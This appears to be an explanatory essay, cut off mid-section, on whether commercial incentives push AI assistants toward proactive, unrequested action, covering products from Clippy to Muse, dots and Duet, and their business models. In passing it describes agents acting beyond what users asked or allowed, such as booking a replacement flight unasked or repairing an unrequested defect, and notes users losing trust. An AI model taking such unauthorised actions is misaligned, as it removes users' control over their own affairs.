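# Does commercial pressure push AI assistants from answering requests to acting on their own?

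## What proactive means, and how the question can be tested

A proactive AI assistant looks for useful work and begins it without a specific request from its user. A reactive assistant does nothing until a user makes a request, and stops when it has met that request. OpenAI's ChatGPT was reactive when the company released it in late 2022. It answered a question and then did nothing until the next one. Between 2025 and late 2026, the main AI companies moved toward assistants that prepare a briefing overnight, send notifications, or watch an inbox and act on what arrives. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a feature that researches topics unprompted and delivers a daily set of updates. The company wrote that using ChatGPT had until then meant "coming to ask a question", which left the burden of the next step on the user.

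OpenAI presents this as a service to users. It is plausibly good business too, since an assistant that starts conversations has more chances to hold attention, gather data and justify a subscription. Models have also improved so much since 2022 that companies may have shipped some of these features simply because they could. Nobody can say how much each explanation accounts for without first defining "proactive", a word that both companies and researchers use loosely.

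### Who starts the work, and how far it goes

Initiative concerns who or what starts a piece of work, which can be the user, an outside event or the assistant. Autonomy is how far the assistant proceeds without further human confirmation, whoever started the work. A coding agent that spends six hours rewriting a payment system because a developer told it to is highly autonomous but not proactive. If an assistant reads a calendar and, unasked, sends a morning reminder to bring a passport, it is being proactive with very little autonomy. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), of Google Labs, make the same distinction in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, defining autonomy as acting without supervision and proactivity as deciding whether and when to act without a prompt.

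Other researchers merge proactivity and autonomy. *The New Social Image* (2026), a study of AI in the workplace, uses a scheme that places reactive, proactive and autonomous systems on one continuum, and *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes a line of work that treats the autonomous pursuit of a goal as a kind of proactivity. In June 2026, *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) still listed a shared account of how proactivity differs from autonomy and automation among the things the field needed to develop. On a single scale, the six-hour coding agent ranks beyond proactive, even though a developer starts the job, however long it is. Every improvement in such agents then looks like evidence that companies are pushing assistants to act unasked.

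Scheduled tasks, which a user sets up once and the assistant repeats at set times or when something changes, are harder to place. The user requested them, perhaps months ago, but the assistant starts each run. Bui and Evangelopoulos give them their own level, between reactive agents and situation-aware agents. Situation-aware agents monitor events continuously, weigh the benefit of speaking up against the disruption of interrupting, and learn from the response. Using public documentation, Bui and Evangelopoulos placed one of five widely deployed coding agents at the reactive level and four at the scheduled level. They found no documentation that any of the five calculates how disruptive an interruption would be or treats staying silent as an option. So in coding, at least, much of what looked like initiative by May 2026 was an agent responding to a timer or trigger that somebody had set.

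### Five dimensions and a cancelled flight

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer vocabulary, describing any piece of unrequested help along five dimensions. Suppose an airline cancels a 7:40 a.m. flight at two that morning, after the traveller has gone to bed. An always-on agent, an assistant that keeps running in the background with access to the user's accounts and tools, detects the airline's email.

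Task scope is whether the help belongs to what the user is currently doing or to something separate. The traveller spent the evening on a budget spreadsheet, so the flight is out-of-task. The anticipation horizon is when the user will need the help: immediately, later in the current working session, or after it. The traveller will need it after the session, at breakfast. The activation trigger is what prompts the assistant to look for work. It can be a user request already in progress, an outside event (the email) or the assistant's own periodic review. Processing timing is whether the work runs while the user is active or in what the paper calls sleep time, when it doesn't compete with anything the user is doing. Processing timing and anticipation horizon are separate choices, because an assistant with spare computing capacity can prepare tomorrow's material this afternoon.

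Intervention depth, the remaining dimension, is how far the unrequested help goes, and it has three levels.

- At *prepare*, the agent collects the alternative flights, the airline's rebooking rules and the traveller's appointments, and neither shows nor changes anything. The traveller wakes, discovers the cancellation and asks for help, and the material is ready.
- At *suggest*, the agent sends a message at six: there is a seat at 9:15 at no extra charge, should it take the seat? That message is an approval request, a message asking the user to allow an action before the assistant carries it out.
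- At *execute*, the agent books the 9:15 at five past two and the traveller learns of it on waking.

An assistant that moves from suggesting to executing also moves from tool AI, which only gives people information to act on, to agent AI, which carries out the action itself. This is useful at two in the morning, when seats are still free. It can also go wrong in ways that the shallower levels do not, since the traveller might have preferred a train or a refund. The 30 participants in Oh and colleagues' human study also lost trust in assistants that went deeper than their users had allowed, even when the outcome was correct. Approval requests avoid that problem, but somebody has to read them. An assistant's oversight cost is the time and attention spent supervising it, plus the errors that supervision misses.

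The trigger dimension also complicates the example of the coding agent. In one of the paper's cases, an agent fixing a parsing error on request notices a separate defect in the same pipeline and repairs that too. The user started the session but never asked for the second repair, so an agent can act on its own initiative within a requested job.

How sure should an assistant be before it steps in? Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave an answer that researchers still use: act unasked only when the expected value of acting, for the user, exceeds that of doing nothing. Let p be the probability that the user wants the help. Let B be the amount by which wanted help leaves the user better off, and C the amount by which unwanted help leaves the user worse off. Acting is worthwhile when pB exceeds (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

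p > C / (B + C).

The threshold moves with intervention depth. If preparing flight options in silence costs the traveller a tenth of what it would be worth when wanted, the agent should do it at any probability above about 9 percent. If a mistaken booking does four times as much harm as a welcome one does good, the agent should be more than 80 percent sure. (The numbers are invented; the dependence on C is the point.)

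### Clippy and Google Now

The argument over whether software should take initiative is much older than language models. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) traces it to a disagreement between the researcher Pattie Maes, who thought growing complexity would force people to delegate to personal software agents, and critics who wanted users to keep direct control. Two companies tried such agents on a mass audience.

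Microsoft shipped Clippy, an animated paperclip that offered help, with Office 97. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, recalls in Hardcore Software's _042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown_ that the hardest part was deciding when the assistant should appear. He thinks the worst mistake was offering help with a letter whenever someone typed "Dear", a name and the return key. Microsoft's researchers had built a more careful prototype for Excel. It estimated the probability that the user wanted help, opened a window only above a threshold that the user could adjust, and closed it with a short apology if the user ignored it. According to *The Lumiere Project* (2013), a later online posting of the team's paper from the 1990s, the Office product kept no lasting profile of the user, did not use the estimate of whether help was welcome, and showed its inferences only when someone asked. The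 interruptions that people hated presumably came from cruder rules, though Sinofsky concludes that the artificial intelligence of the day was inadequate for a product with so many commands. Microsoft (2001) turned Clippy off by default in Office XP, explaining that the software was now so easy to use that nobody needed it.

From 2012, Google Now showed cards with traffic, appointments and travel details, drawn from a user's calendar, location and search history. Fierce Network's *Google's Now on Tap faces pressure from Microsoft's Bing and internal departures* summarises a 2015 report by the news site Re/code, which relied on unnamed sources and put usage above 100 million people a month. According to that report, Google had moved the product out of Android and into its search business, given it lower priority than Android and Chrome, and lost much of the original team. Google dropped the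 name in 2017 and upgraded the feed of content matched to users' interests. Search Engine Land's *Google Now is dead, long live ‘the feed’* observed that Google had good reason to keep its brand and some form of search in front of mobile users all day. Search Engine Land's *New native Discovery ad campaigns from Google monetize Discover feed* reported that, two years later, the feed had 800 million monthly users and carried advertisements for the first time.

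Some users disliked the change. *Google Now is being left to wither and die* (Android Central, 2018) describes how its columnist went from relying on the cards every day to forgetting about the feed for days at a time. When Google later closed Assistant Snapshot, a small remnant of Google Now, 9to5Google blamed the failure of the whole idea on immature technology and Google's habit of abandoning projects. It also doubted that most people wanted anything other than a grid of apps.

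Clippy looks like a product that the technology could not support and users rejected. Google Now is harder to square with the idea that commercial pressure makes assistants proactive, because Google kept the unrequested content that could carry advertising and let the unrequested personal assistance fade. This suggests that commercial pressure can also work against a proactive assistant.

### Three explanations and what they predict

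Commercial pressure means the gain in revenue, users or funding that a company expects from a feature, or the loss it fears if only rivals offer it. Because this definition depends on what the company expects, a feature that loses money can still result from commercial pressure.

The commercial explanation is that companies gave assistants initiative because they stood to gain from it. The capability explanation is that models became reliable enough to work unprompted, and companies shipped what had started to work. The demand explanation is that people wanted this kind of help. Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, comes close to the demand explanation in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, writing that most people have used only a fraction of the intelligence available to them and that Pulse helps even when they do not know what to ask. But this is a claim about what would benefit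 people, and it could be true even if they never wanted an assistant to act unprompted.

The three explanations overlap, because companies mostly earn money by selling people things they want, and they cannot sell what their models cannot do. To separate the explanations, we would need to know whether assistants would have taken on as much initiative, as early and with the same default settings, if the companies had nothing extra to gain. Nobody can observe that directly, but the explanations predict different things.

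| | Companies gain from it | Models became able to do it | Users want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch timing | Launches follow rivals' launches or a need for revenue or funding | Launches follow jumps in model reliability, whatever rivals do | Launches follow requests and heavy use of manual versions |
| Default settings | On, with frequent prompts and an obscure off switch | Deeper intervention as measured error rates fall | Whatever most users pick when given a plain choice |
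| Pricing | Free where initiative brings in data or advertising; otherwise a reason to upgrade or use more | Prices follow computing costs down | People pay extra for initiative itself |
| User behaviour | Many people leave the feature on and few act on its output | Use rises when accuracy rises | People switch it on, keep it on and grant it more permissions |
| Products withdrawn | Liked products go if they earn little | Unreliable products go, and return with better models | Products that people ignore or disable go |

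Launch timing is the weakest of these tests, since a better model and a rival's announcement often arrive in the same month. Default settings are better evidence because they can be compared with Horvitz's rule, in which B is the benefit to the user. A company that profits from every contact has a reason to add its own gain to B. If it does, the threshold for acting falls, and its assistant will step in more often than users would choose. A weak model also interrupts at the wrong moments, but it should miss chances to give welcome help about as often, and both errors should become less common as models improve.

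The evidence from Pulse is mixed. OpenAI offered it first to Pro subscribers, which is equally consistent with rationing expensive computation and with giving people a reason to upgrade. Connections to email and calendar were off by default, according to Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you*. That looks like deference to users, although Axios also noted that the product would encourage them to share more private data. OpenAI later retired Pulse and pointed users to scheduled tasks. It explained in a help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, that proactive features work best when users can steer them and that tasks had drawn strong engagement. The change gave some of the initiative back to users, which favours the demand explanation if OpenAI's stated reasons are true, but high running costs could have led to the same decision.

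### What each kind of evidence can show

Launch records establish the order of events but not companies' motives. Business documents are better evidence of motive, and what executives write to each other deserves more weight than launch posts, where companies describe almost any feature as a service to users. Theoretical arguments show what would follow from certain assumptions about competition, so their strength depends on whether those assumptions hold.

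Experiments can compare users given an assistant that waits with users given one that steps in. They can show how stepping in affects users, but not why companies build such assistants. They can also mislead about users, as when Clippy drew frequent praise in Microsoft's usability tests, according to Sinofsky's Hardcore Software. Surveys record what people say they want, without their having to give anything up for it. Usage data record what people do, but a feature that is on by default will have users even if nobody wanted it, so the informative figures are for people who switched it on or off themselves. Measuring how long users spend checking an assistant's unrequested work helps test the demand explanation in particular. If checking takes more time than the work was worth, the benefit to users doesn't explain well why such assistants spread, unless users fail to notice the loss.

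Open-source software offers a rough comparison group. Oh and colleagues point to frameworks such as OpenClaw, which let anyone run an always-available assistant on their own device. If many people install such agents and let them act unasked, with no subscription seller choosing the defaults, then capability and demand are enough to produce proactive assistants. Commercial pressure would then be needed only to explain how fast the large companies made the shift and which settings they chose.

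## The record of product launches, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and for more than two years it only replied to users. By December 2026 it included agents that text people first. Most of the change came after September 2025. During the busiest period, which lasted about six weeks, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched an assistant that looks for work on its own.

### Reminders, and an agent that waited for orders

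In January 2025 OpenAI released Tasks to paying subscribers, which let them schedule ChatGPT to send a reminder on a certain date or a report every morning. ChatGPT could now message the user first, but the user chose the subject and the time.

ChatGPT agent followed six months later. It operates its own computer, browses websites and fills in forms. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described it as "proactively choosing from a toolbox of agentic skills". This is a loose use of "proactively", because the agent chose only which tools to use. OpenAI's examples all start with a request, such as planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. The agent could carry out tasks with much more autonomy than earlier versions of ChatGPT, but it took no more initiative in starting them.

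### What Pulse did each night, and why it ended

Pulse, launched on 25 September 2025, was the first version of ChatGPT to choose its own subjects. Each night it picked topics based on a subscriber's saved memories, past chats and reactions to earlier editions, along with news and trends. It researched these topics and presented the results the next morning as illustrated cards. Someone who had asked about an urban garden might receive tips for the coming season. A student who was planning time off during a grant period in Taiwan received a card about matching the dates to the release of train tickets, and told OpenAI that it was several steps ahead of the conversation. If the subscriber connected a calendar, Pulse might also draft a meeting agenda. In terms of intervention depth, Pulse prepared and suggested but never executed.

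Some of the design fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI wanted to capture attention. The set of cards was finite and ended with a message saying that was all for today. A card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question.

The settings gave users less control. Pulse required ChatGPT's memory to be on, and OpenAI's help page explained how to turn Pulse off but not how to turn it on, so it apparently ran for any eligible subscriber with memory enabled. To turn it off, users had to switch off a toggle named for memories, which also stopped ChatGPT from using memories in other proactive suggestions. A separate toggle named for Pulse removed it only from new chats, not from the sidebar.

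OpenAI launched Pulse on mobile phones for Pro subscribers and planned to extend it to the cheaper Plus plan, then to everyone. Pulse reached the web but not the Plus plan. In mid-2026, OpenAI gave Pro users 14 days' notice that it was retiring the feature. It cited the value of letting users steer and the popularity of scheduled tasks, which it had also added to Pulse.

To replace Pulse, users could ask ChatGPT for daily suggestions based on past chats and emails, and it would schedule a morning digest covering recurring interests, travel, school, bills and appointments. The content was much the same as Pulse's, but subscribers now received it only if they asked.

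The argument about steering is more believable than such explanations usually are, because the company had reported the same thing before it had a retirement to justify. When it tested Pulse with college students before launch, many of them began to find it useful only once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. This was a problem for a product meant to spare people from having to know what to ask.

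But steering probably doesn't fully explain why OpenAI retired Pulse. On 21 April 2026, before the retirement, TestingCatalog (2026), which reports on unreleased software features, described a hidden section of ChatGPT, codenamed Hermes, for building agents that run around the clock. The next day, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents that teams could share and that kept working in the cloud while everyone was away. OpenAI was therefore already building more ambitious agents when it closed Pulse, and may simply have closed it to make room for them. About three months after the retirement, it launched dots, its own always-on agents.

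### Google, OpenClaw and Instinct

Google's *Help boost your daily productivity with CC* (2025), published on 16 December, introduced CC, an experimental agent that reads a user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive and emails a summary of the day ahead each morning. CC went slightly further than Pulse by also drafting emails that nobody had asked for and leaving them ready to send. Adults in the United States and Canada could join a waitlist, with priority for paying subscribers. Google did not enroll Gmail users automatically, according to Google Labs' *Get ahead of your day with CC*.

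OpenClaw, the open-source agent software, became popular in early 2026. In *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, the investor and blogger Siegler (2026) describes it as a wake-up call for the large companies. Siegler writes that Nvidia built a product on top of OpenClaw to deal with OpenClaw's security problems, and that Meta tried to buy the agent company Manus until China blocked the deal. According to Siegler, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft all had talking points ready, but their products were not quite ready.

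Google announced two additions to the Gemini app at its annual developer conference in May, according to The Next Web's *Gemini gets a morning routine, a new look, and an AI agent* (2026). Daily Brief, available immediately to paying subscribers in the United States, is a morning digest that ranks the most pressing items from the user's inbox, calendar and task list and suggests next steps. Spark, an agent that runs in Google's cloud, went first to US subscribers on the most expensive plan. Coverage presented the pair as Gemini's move from reactive to proactive, a description that fits Daily Brief better than Spark. Spark is mainly for handing over long tasks, as Sharma (2026) explains in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*, so the user starts the work. Google opened Spark to the middle-priced plan in the United States on 24 July, and to top-tier subscribers in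 most other countries.

The startup Instinct went further with an assistant that has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer, which it uses to book trips or cancel subscriptions. It has no app; people text it, phone it or forward it emails. In *Instinct invite* (2026), Mark Neely, an adviser in Sydney, describes getting a morning news brief, warnings about the commute and suggestions that were sometimes a complete surprise. Instinct was still invite-only when it raised $1 billion in late September, according to 虎嗅网's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026), a Chinese interview with its founder. The deal valued the company, then about a year old, at $10 billion, four times its valuation a month earlier.

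### Muse, dots and Duet

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, reported that adults in the United States could message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. A user gives Muse a goal, such as selling a car for more money, and it makes a plan, opens a browser, fills in forms and keeps working after the user closes the app. It also makes suggestions unprompted. In an example from Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, proposes a menu for their dinner party and remembers the guests' dietary restrictions. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys anything.

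Three weeks later OpenAI launched dots at DevDay, its annual event for developers. A dot works on a goal between conversations, using its own cloud computer and any apps its owner has connected. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record a gradual release to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans, excluding Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A month later OpenAI began testing texting with Pro users in the United States, which allowed a dot to text its owner first.

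OpenAI's description of dots changed during the autumn. In September it told users to give a dot a goal and define what it could do alone. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, promised that dots would "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, describes the same service as a standing assignment that the user gives the dot. If Keverenge is right, the service is closer to a scheduled task than to initiative, and OpenAI's advertising makes dots sound more proactive than they are. Another of OpenAI's examples does seem to start with the dot, which notices that a television its owner bought weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks whether the shop matches prices, and begins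 a refund request once the owner approves.

Anthropic followed on 21 October with Claude Duet, an app for professionals and small-business owners. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the app sends a brief each morning, watches connected apps during the day and messages the user only when something needs attention. Shao (2026) reported in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* that it can find an unpaid invoice and draft the reminder without waiting for a prompt. Duet checks accounts every few hours rather than continuously. Subscribers to two paid plans in the United States could join a waitlist.

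The table codes each product as it stood at launch.

| Product and launch | What starts the work | Deepest unrequested help | Default setting | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | User's request | None | Not applicable | Free, to anyone with an account |
| ChatGPT Tasks, January 2025 | Time set by the user | None beyond the task set up | Off until the user creates a task | Paying subscribers |
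| Pulse, September 2025 | Assistant's nightly review | Suggest | Apparently on with memory; email and calendar off | Pro subscribers, on mobile |
| CC, December 2025 | Assistant's daily review | Suggest, with drafts attached | Off until sign-up | Waitlist, US and Canada, paying subscribers first |
| OpenClaw, popular from early 2026 | Whatever its owner sets up | Execute, if its owner allows it | Off until installed | Anyone able to install it |
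| Gemini Spark, May 2026 | Mainly tasks the user hands over | Little; approval needed for purchases | Off until the user hands over a task | Top-tier subscribers, US |
| Instinct, by August 2026 | Requests and its own review | Suggest; execute on standing instructions | Off until sign-up, then messages from the start | Invitation only, free |
| Muse, September 2026 | Requests, goals and its own review | Suggest; approval needed for emails and purchases | Off until sign-up; user picks the apps | US adults, with a free tier |
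| dots, September 2026 | Goals, events and its own review | Suggest; execute within the owner's rules | Off until created; off for Enterprise | Pro and Business Premium, with regional exclusions |
| Claude Duet, October 2026 | Its own review every few hours, and requests | Suggest, with drafts attached | Off until sign-up | Waitlist, US Pro and Max subscribers |

The depth of unprompted action increased less than the publicity implies. Muse and Duet can both do a great deal on request, but when unprompted they mostly make a suggestion and wait for approval. Since Pulse, assistants have become better at carrying out a suggestion once the user approves it. A Pulse card about train tickets left the reader to buy them, whereas a dot can request the refund itself.

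SpaceXAI, formed when SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's xAI, was beta testing its Grok Bot before Muse appeared. Siegler thinks it may have been the first of the big companies to move, though mainly with tasks for work. On 1 September, Siegler also wrote that Apple was about to launch Siri AI, with many of the same abilities, and that Microsoft was working toward a single app that would do everything. Amazon was reportedly developing a more capable Alexa. In late October, Siegler (2026) reported in *Profoundly Proactive* that Muse was still at the top of Apple's App Store, with Grok Bot climbing and Microsoft's Copilot not far behind.

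In China, ByteDance, Tencent and Manus had all launched comparable personal agents by 1 October, according to 虎嗅网. *“个人AI代理”凭什么收费？* (鲍) counted 122 assistant products, some for consumers and some for businesses, at the end of September, in a field that had become much more active within weeks.

### Imitation or a shared jump in ability

Muse, dots and Duet came out within 43 days of each other. Siegler (2026) wrote in *The AI Assistant Wars* that the field had gone from early interest to "full-on war" in six weeks. Either copying or a shared improvement in models would produce launches this close together.

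OpenAI was working on always-on agents at least 20 weeks before Muse launched. In June, Anthropic had released Claude Tag, which follows discussions in the workplace chat program Slack and checks back on unfinished tasks. So neither company got the idea from Muse, though they could have got it from OpenClaw. OpenClaw also showed them that the technology roughly worked, that people wanted it and that somebody else might supply it, so the explanations are hard to separate.

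Muse could still have affected the timing of dots and Duet. The evidence for dots is weak. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) cites a source at OpenAI who said that staff had worked long hours and that the company had held back nearly all major launches for two weeks to release them together at DevDay. This suggests that OpenAI was rushing to launch more than 20 products at its own annual event, which it might have done without Muse. The evidence for Duet is stronger. Shao suggests that its launch may have been partly defensive, since Anthropic risked losing daily contact with users who preferred its model but had no Claude assistant. This is a reporter's interpretation of Anthropic's incentives, without testimony from inside the company.

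Waitlists are common, so a rushed one is weak evidence of commercial pressure. Google used one for CC in December 2025, long before the autumn wave, and OpenAI often starts with its most expensive plans, as it did with its coding tool Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the company limited dots at first because they use a lot of computing power and because it wanted to learn how people would use them. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched before announcing what continued use would cost. This is a more telling detail and suggests some haste, although companies do the same with ordinary previews.

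The companies' references to one another also reveal little about commercial pressure. Meta called Muse the first personal agent "built for everyone" and claimed protections that no other agent had, so it clearly had rivals in mind. OpenAI's release notes and Anthropic's account of Duet's design mention only each company's own earlier work. If announcements were a reliable guide to commercial pressure, the followers would be the ones comparing themselves with the leader.

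The models used in these products are better evidence for a shared jump in ability. Meta built Muse on what it called its most capable model to date, OpenAI ran dots on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time, and Anthropic designed Duet around Claude Opus 5.5. Small companies launched products at the same time, as one would expect if a technical barrier had fallen for everyone. The Chinese launches also support this explanation, since Muse was not on sale in China, but they are weaker evidence because any developer could learn from OpenClaw.

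OpenAI already had most of the parts in 2025. Tasks could run on a schedule, ChatGPT agent could shop on a website, and Pulse could pick a subject without being told. OpenAI took another year to combine them. The wait for better models may explain the delay, because an assistant that acts unsupervised on other people's websites has to be more reliable than one that only writes briefings. But better models don't explain why companies started offering unrequested briefings when they did, since models could summarise an inbox well before Pulse and CC existed.

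In May 2026, Google released Daily Brief, which closely resembled OpenAI's Pulse. At about the same time, OpenAI retired Pulse and kept the digest only for users who asked for it. If OpenAI had been driven mainly by fear of a rival's feature, it would more likely have improved Pulse or given it to more people. This is a small test, but the result fits the demand explanation better than imitation.

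Competition is easier to see in what happened after the launches. Google had already widened access to Spark once before Muse appeared, but it made Spark free on 18 November (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google just made its best Gemini agent free*), ten weeks after the free Muse came out. Two weeks later, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers and to Europe. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes the decision as a response to Meta, while OpenAI attributes it to more efficient models. Both could be true, since lower costs make it possible to respond quickly to a popular rival with a wider release.

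The dates suggest that the large companies were moving toward always-on agents before any of them had a successful product to copy. They also suggest that rivalry then made the companies release the agents sooner and to more people than they otherwise would have, though how much sooner is unknown.

Default settings at launch give little evidence that companies forced proactive assistants on people. Apart from Pulse, every proactive product in the table required users to join, install or create something first, and to connect their own accounts. This was partly unavoidable, because an assistant cannot read an inbox until someone connects it. Once people had joined, some companies did not wait for requests. Instinct messaged new users from the start to tell them what it could do, which Siegler considers essential because people often make no requests when the choice is unlimited.

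OpenAI also changed its defaults during the autumn. In October it began testing a Codex feature, on by default, that predicts the user's next message. The feature fills in the message box but doesn't send anything, so a wrong guess does little harm, and by Horvitz's rule a low threshold for offering one is reasonable. Dots can do much more. OpenAI left them off by default for Enterprise customers in September, but by 2 December, nine weeks later, it had turned them on by default. Presumably this lets employees create a dot rather than starting one in every inbox. Even so, an employer who makes no decision now gets always-on agents, and would have got none in September.

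## How proactive assistants earn money and what they cost to run

When OpenAI extended dots to the Plus plan in December 2026, the cheapest subscription that included a dot fell from $100 to $20 a month. Meta already offered Muse free to most users. Both companies had admitted that autumn that such agents were expensive to run, so they were widening access to products that may well have been losing money. How they hope to recover that money matters because an assistant that starts its own work affects income very differently depending on who pays and for what.

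### Subscriptions

Under a flat monthly fee, a subscriber pays the same whether an agent sits idle or checks an inbox every half hour. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) makes this point about SpaceX's agent, whose most frequent users raise the company's costs without necessarily paying more. Proactive features can still earn money indirectly, by leading people to buy a more expensive plan or keep the one they have.

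Dots at first gave ChatGPT subscribers a reason to upgrade to Pro, for an extra $80 a month. OpenAI removed that reason when it included them in Plus at no extra cost. Each Pro subscriber who now downgrades costs the company as much as four new Plus subscribers bring in. OpenAI presumably expects to gain more from the much larger number of people who will pay $20, many of whom could otherwise use Muse for free. Altman had told reporters in September to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of a report in the newsletter Platformer. Platformer's Casey Newton estimated that a dot did about two hours of work in return for 15 minutes of effort; at most professional wages, that is worth more than a month of Plus.

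An agent that has access to someone's email and has received weeks of instructions is also tedious to replace. Ortiz, a long-standing sceptic about agents, set up a dot on a whim and began receiving unrequested notifications about things it had found, which were good enough to change Ortiz's mind. Ortiz thinks OpenAI is letting Enterprise customers use dots at no extra cost until 13 January 2027 in the hope that businesses will become hooked in the same way. According to Ortiz, dots come on by default that same day, when any new charge would also begin. The default favours OpenAI, but a free trial keeps customers only if they like the product, so the trial could reflect customer demand as well as commercial pressure.

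### Usage fees

Developers who build on OpenAI's models pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* listed these prices per million tokens:

| Model | Text the model reads | Text the model reuses | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

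With this kind of pricing, every unrequested check earns the model's supplier money. The low price for reused text suits an always-on agent, which rereads the same instructions and history each time it wakes. OpenAI advertised that low price as giving developers more room to build such agents. But the developer sees the bill and can switch to a cheaper model or make the agent wake less often, which limits how much the supplier can profit from pointless activity.

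Consumers mostly encounter usage fees in the form of an allowance. Grok Bot subscribers have one that can run out early, and Meta plans to charge Muse users who want more tokens or more advanced models. When an assistant uses part of an allowance on work nobody requested, its user must wait or pay sooner. This gives companies an incentive to let assistants do more unrequested work, but it doesn't show that any company has acted on that incentive.

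### Advertising, and the chatbots that write first

In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm that was helping Meta train customisable chatbots to message people unprompted on Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. Alignerr called the work Project Omni. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the guidelines said the project would provide value for users and "ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". In one sample message, a film-themed bot wishes the user a harmonious day, asks about new favourite soundtracks and offers recommendations for the next movie night.

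Retention was therefore the project's stated goal. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) reports that human reviewers checked that each message was friendly, relevant and within the rules, and that Alignerr also used an internal Meta tool for grading. Neither retention nor these grades directly measure whether recipients were glad to hear from a bot, though retention would fall if annoyed people stopped coming back. Meta may have tracked recipients' reactions separately. The guidelines came from a contractor and told reviewers how to grade messages, so they are incomplete evidence of how Meta judged the project.

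The rules allowed a bot to write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and it had to stop if the person ignored its follow-up. These limits suggest that the company cared about more than the number of contacts, but they would also make sense if it cared only about retention, because pestering people drives them away.

People who return to Meta's apps see more advertisements, and heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* describes the purpose of the chatbots as keeping users on those platforms. Meta had tried something similar with 28 AI characters that chatted and posted pictures. It switched them off in early 2025 after a controversy in which some people found they could not block them.

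Conversations also produce data. From 16 December 2025, Meta used what people told its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the advertisements and recommendations they saw. Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to opt out was to stop using the chatbot. Under this policy, a bot that starts a conversation can earn money both by bringing the user back and by collecting information for advertising, such as the user's answer to the question about movie night.

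Engadget connects Project Omni with Meta's forecast that generative AI would bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and as much as $1.4 trillion by 2035. The forecast is weak evidence about these bots because, according to SiliconANGLE, Meta expected most of the money to come from sharing revenue with companies that use its Llama models. The leaked goal is much better evidence because Alignerr wrote it for people doing the work rather than for customers or investors. It shows that by mid-2025 at least one large company was developing unprompted messages partly to keep users, but it doesn't establish the same motive for assistants that do errands, such as Muse.

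### A share of each sale

On Meta's earnings call of 21 October 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that businesses would pay a fee when Meta's Muse agent helped them complete a sale, while most people would use it free. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported that the average purchase through Muse was above $200. Zuckerberg also said that Meta's existing apps earned several hundred dollars a year from each American user and that Muse would eventually earn more.

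That is an ambitious target. Suppose Meta charged merchants 5 percent, an invented figure, and wanted to reach $300 a year per user. Muse would earn $10 on a $200 purchase, so each user would have to make 30 such purchases a year, about one every 12 days.

A commission rewards only initiative that ends in a purchase. Meta can charge the shop if Muse turns a saved recipe into a grocery order, but it earns nothing when Muse reminds someone to call their sister. This bias could grow as merchants get better at measuring which sales Muse caused. Sunny K S points out in *Meta's Muse AI* that merchants will need to separate additional sales from purchases that would have happened anyway. Someone who asks Muse to order a particular kettle was probably going to buy it. If merchants insist on paying only for additional sales, unprompted suggestions will be worth more to Meta than requests.

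Muse asks for approval before it buys anything, which protects users from unwanted purchases and costs Meta little, since Meta earns its commission once the user agrees. The commission therefore gives Meta more reason to suggest purchases often than to make them unasked. Meta also gains a say in which sellers people find. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects uneven adoption among businesses that don't want to hand over their relationships with customers.

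Meta usually builds a large audience before it tries to make money from a product. An analyst asked on the call whether Meta could afford to do that with Muse, given the much higher costs. Zuckerberg replied that Meta would work on making money "somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook", citing the computing bill and the amount of shopping already taking place. In this case, the expense of running a proactive assistant means that its maker needs people to buy things sooner.

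OpenAI could follow. Plus users in the United States can now complete purchases inside ChatGPT through a feature called Wallet, with their approval.

### What the companies say about their motives

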